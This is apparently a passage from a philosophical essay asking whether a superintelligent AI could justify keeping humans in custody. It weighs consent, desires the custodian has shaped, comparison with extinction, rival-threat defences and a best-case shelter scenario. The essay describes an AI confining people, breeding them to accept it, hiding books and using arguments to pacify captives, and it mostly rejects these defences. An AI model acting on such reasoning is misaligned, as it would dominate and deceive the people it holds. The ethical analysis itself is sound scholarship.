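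Captives can also refuse to work, go on hunger strike or, unless the AI controls their reproduction, decide not to bring children into the same conditions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* treats people's ability to withhold future output as a bargaining chip. A captive's refusal matters morally even if it has no practical effect, because an AI that continues anyway can no longer claim to have the captive's agreement.

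People can also compare their lives with freer ones, which may make harsh custody worse for them than for livestock. A caged hen presumably does not think about how other hens live, but a captive who reads history knows what he is missing. The AI could keep this from him by hiding the books, but if he then said he was content, he would be judging his life without knowing what else was possible.

Free people sometimes accept hard confinement. Submariners spend months under water, and some monks and nuns rarely leave their monasteries. Their agreement counts for a great deal because they knew about other lives, could have said no, and can usually leave eventually. Captives lack at least some of these advantages, so their agreement would count for less.

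Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks that kindness cannot make up for this lack of power. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never do. On this view, a government can avoid dominating its citizens only if they can effectively contest its decisions. Sparrow argues that people could not contest the decisions of a superintelligent AI, so they would be unfree even if it treated them well, like pets with a kind owner. He adds that people who survive only as long as an AI allows will have a strong incentive to please it, which is a reason to distrust any praise they give it.

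This standard is demanding because it counts people as slaves even if their ruler never interferes with them. Someone who finds it too demanding can still agree that acceptance means little if the AI would ignore a refusal.

### Acceptance that the custodian has shaped

An AI that brought people up from birth, or chose their genes, could make them likely to accept custody. Everyone's upbringing shapes what they want, so outside influence alone can't make acceptance worthless. Bales discusses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele that helps to show which kinds of influence do. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed about her studies, so the dean of her department hypnotises her until she is as driven as Ann. The two women now want the same things, but only Ann seems to be living by her own values.

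Bales thinks a creator impairs people's autonomy if it creates them with certain desires because those desires serve the creator. He adds that their autonomy can survive if the creator has their flourishing in mind and leaves them substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. On this view, an AI that breeds children to love small rooms because small rooms are cheap impairs their autonomy, but a parent who teaches a child to love music need not.

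Bradley and Saad give several reasons to doubt that OpenMind could obtain Emma's consent. She can't consent beforehand to the process that gives her the values she would use to decide. The company also has to deceive her to test whether she is safe, so her consent isn't informed, and her mind changes so much during training that her agreement at one stage is weak evidence that she would agree at the next. They think the evidence of consent should be especially strong because the treatment is not mainly for her benefit, just as doctors should be surer that someone consents to giving a stranger a kidney than to routine treatment. Most of these problems would also apply to people bred in custody, who would learn from their keeper what counts as a reasonable life.

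The philosopher Stephen Petersen argues in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) that it is permissible to design intelligent robots to want to serve human ends. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry about the temptation to build machines that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. In their main example, as Bradley and Saad retell it, a conscious probe flies joyfully into the sun to collect data, believing that it has freely chosen the mission.

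Petersen was writing about robots, but anyone who accepts his conclusion has to say whether an AI may design people who want to serve it. If it may not, there must be a relevant difference between a robot with a human-like mind and a human being. The most obvious candidate is that human captives would also have ordinary desires for privacy, friendship and adventure, which custody would frustrate. An AI that also removed those desires would remove this difference, but few people would judge the AI more favorably for it.

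If the captives really are happy, their happiness helps make their lives worth living, even if they were shaped to be content. This supports the premise that the AI has given them good lives, but it doesn't mean they have given the AI permission to hold them.

### Better than extinction

People may say that keeping humans in custody would at least be better than human extinction. That depends partly on how bad the custody is. For captives with lives worth living, continuing to live is usually better than being killed. For people who have not been born, it depends on whether adding lives like theirs improves the world. On the total view, adding lives worth living does improve it, but on a critical-level view it may not.

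Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to end up in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life. One could agree with them and still prefer the terrarium to extinction.

But that preference would not justify the AI's conduct. A hostage is right to prefer being locked up to being shot, and may even bargain for it, without conceding that the kidnapper is entitled to hold him. The comparison with extinction helps the AI's defense only if the AI could not have left people alive and free. If the AI was the threat, it could have done so by not attacking them.

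An AI might defend harsh custody by saying that a rival would otherwise have killed everyone. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence, in which OpenMind says that less ethical companies would treat minds like Emma's even worse. They reply that if every company reasoned this way, the companies would create the race that each of them feared. The same could be true of rival AIs, though the defence would be stronger for an AI that faced a real enemy and had tried to make peace.

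An AI might not care whether the larder argument justifies its conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares think that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, which developers will probably miss if they rush. Refuting the argument would not lead an indifferent AI to release anyone. Such an AI might still use the argument to keep its captives quiet, and Salt's complaint that meat eaters chose their reason after deciding to eat meat would then apply to it too. An AI might also treat people well without considering what it was entitled to do, either because it had good values or because cruelty did not serve its interests.

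### The strongest case for the AI

The AI's defence would be strongest if several conditions held together. Suppose a natural disaster that the AI had no part in causing has made the Earth's surface uninhabitable. The shelters are cramped, everyone has to work long hours to keep the air clean, and the AI has honestly looked for a gentler arrangement and found none. It tells people the truth about how others once lived, and changes the rules when they show it a better way. They are glad to be alive, and they ask it to help them have children.

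Mund's principle would probably excuse the AI, because it is doing the best it can for each person, their lives are worth living, and it wrongs nobody else. The children's parents have chosen to have them, so the AI doesn't need a right of its own to create people. Bales doubts that parents act wrongly by having a child in a very repressive society, and these parents seem to have at least as good a defence. Shiffrin would still object that the parents impose hardship on children who needed no rescue, but she has much the same worry about all parents.

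The AI's defence now depends mostly on the disaster and on what the AI does for people. It could give the same defence of the long hours to someone who was born before the disaster and owes the AI nothing. The children's existence matters only to whether it was wrong to help create them. If the surface became habitable again, the AI would have to open the doors, and it could not refuse on the grounds that the younger people were born in the shelters.

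Captives would have trouble checking an AI's claim that no milder custody was possible, since the AI would know far more about the shelters than they did. The claim also becomes harder to believe the more capable the AI is. If *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity* is right that an advanced AI could keep people well using negligible resources, such an AI could rarely say truthfully that harsh custody was the best it could offer.
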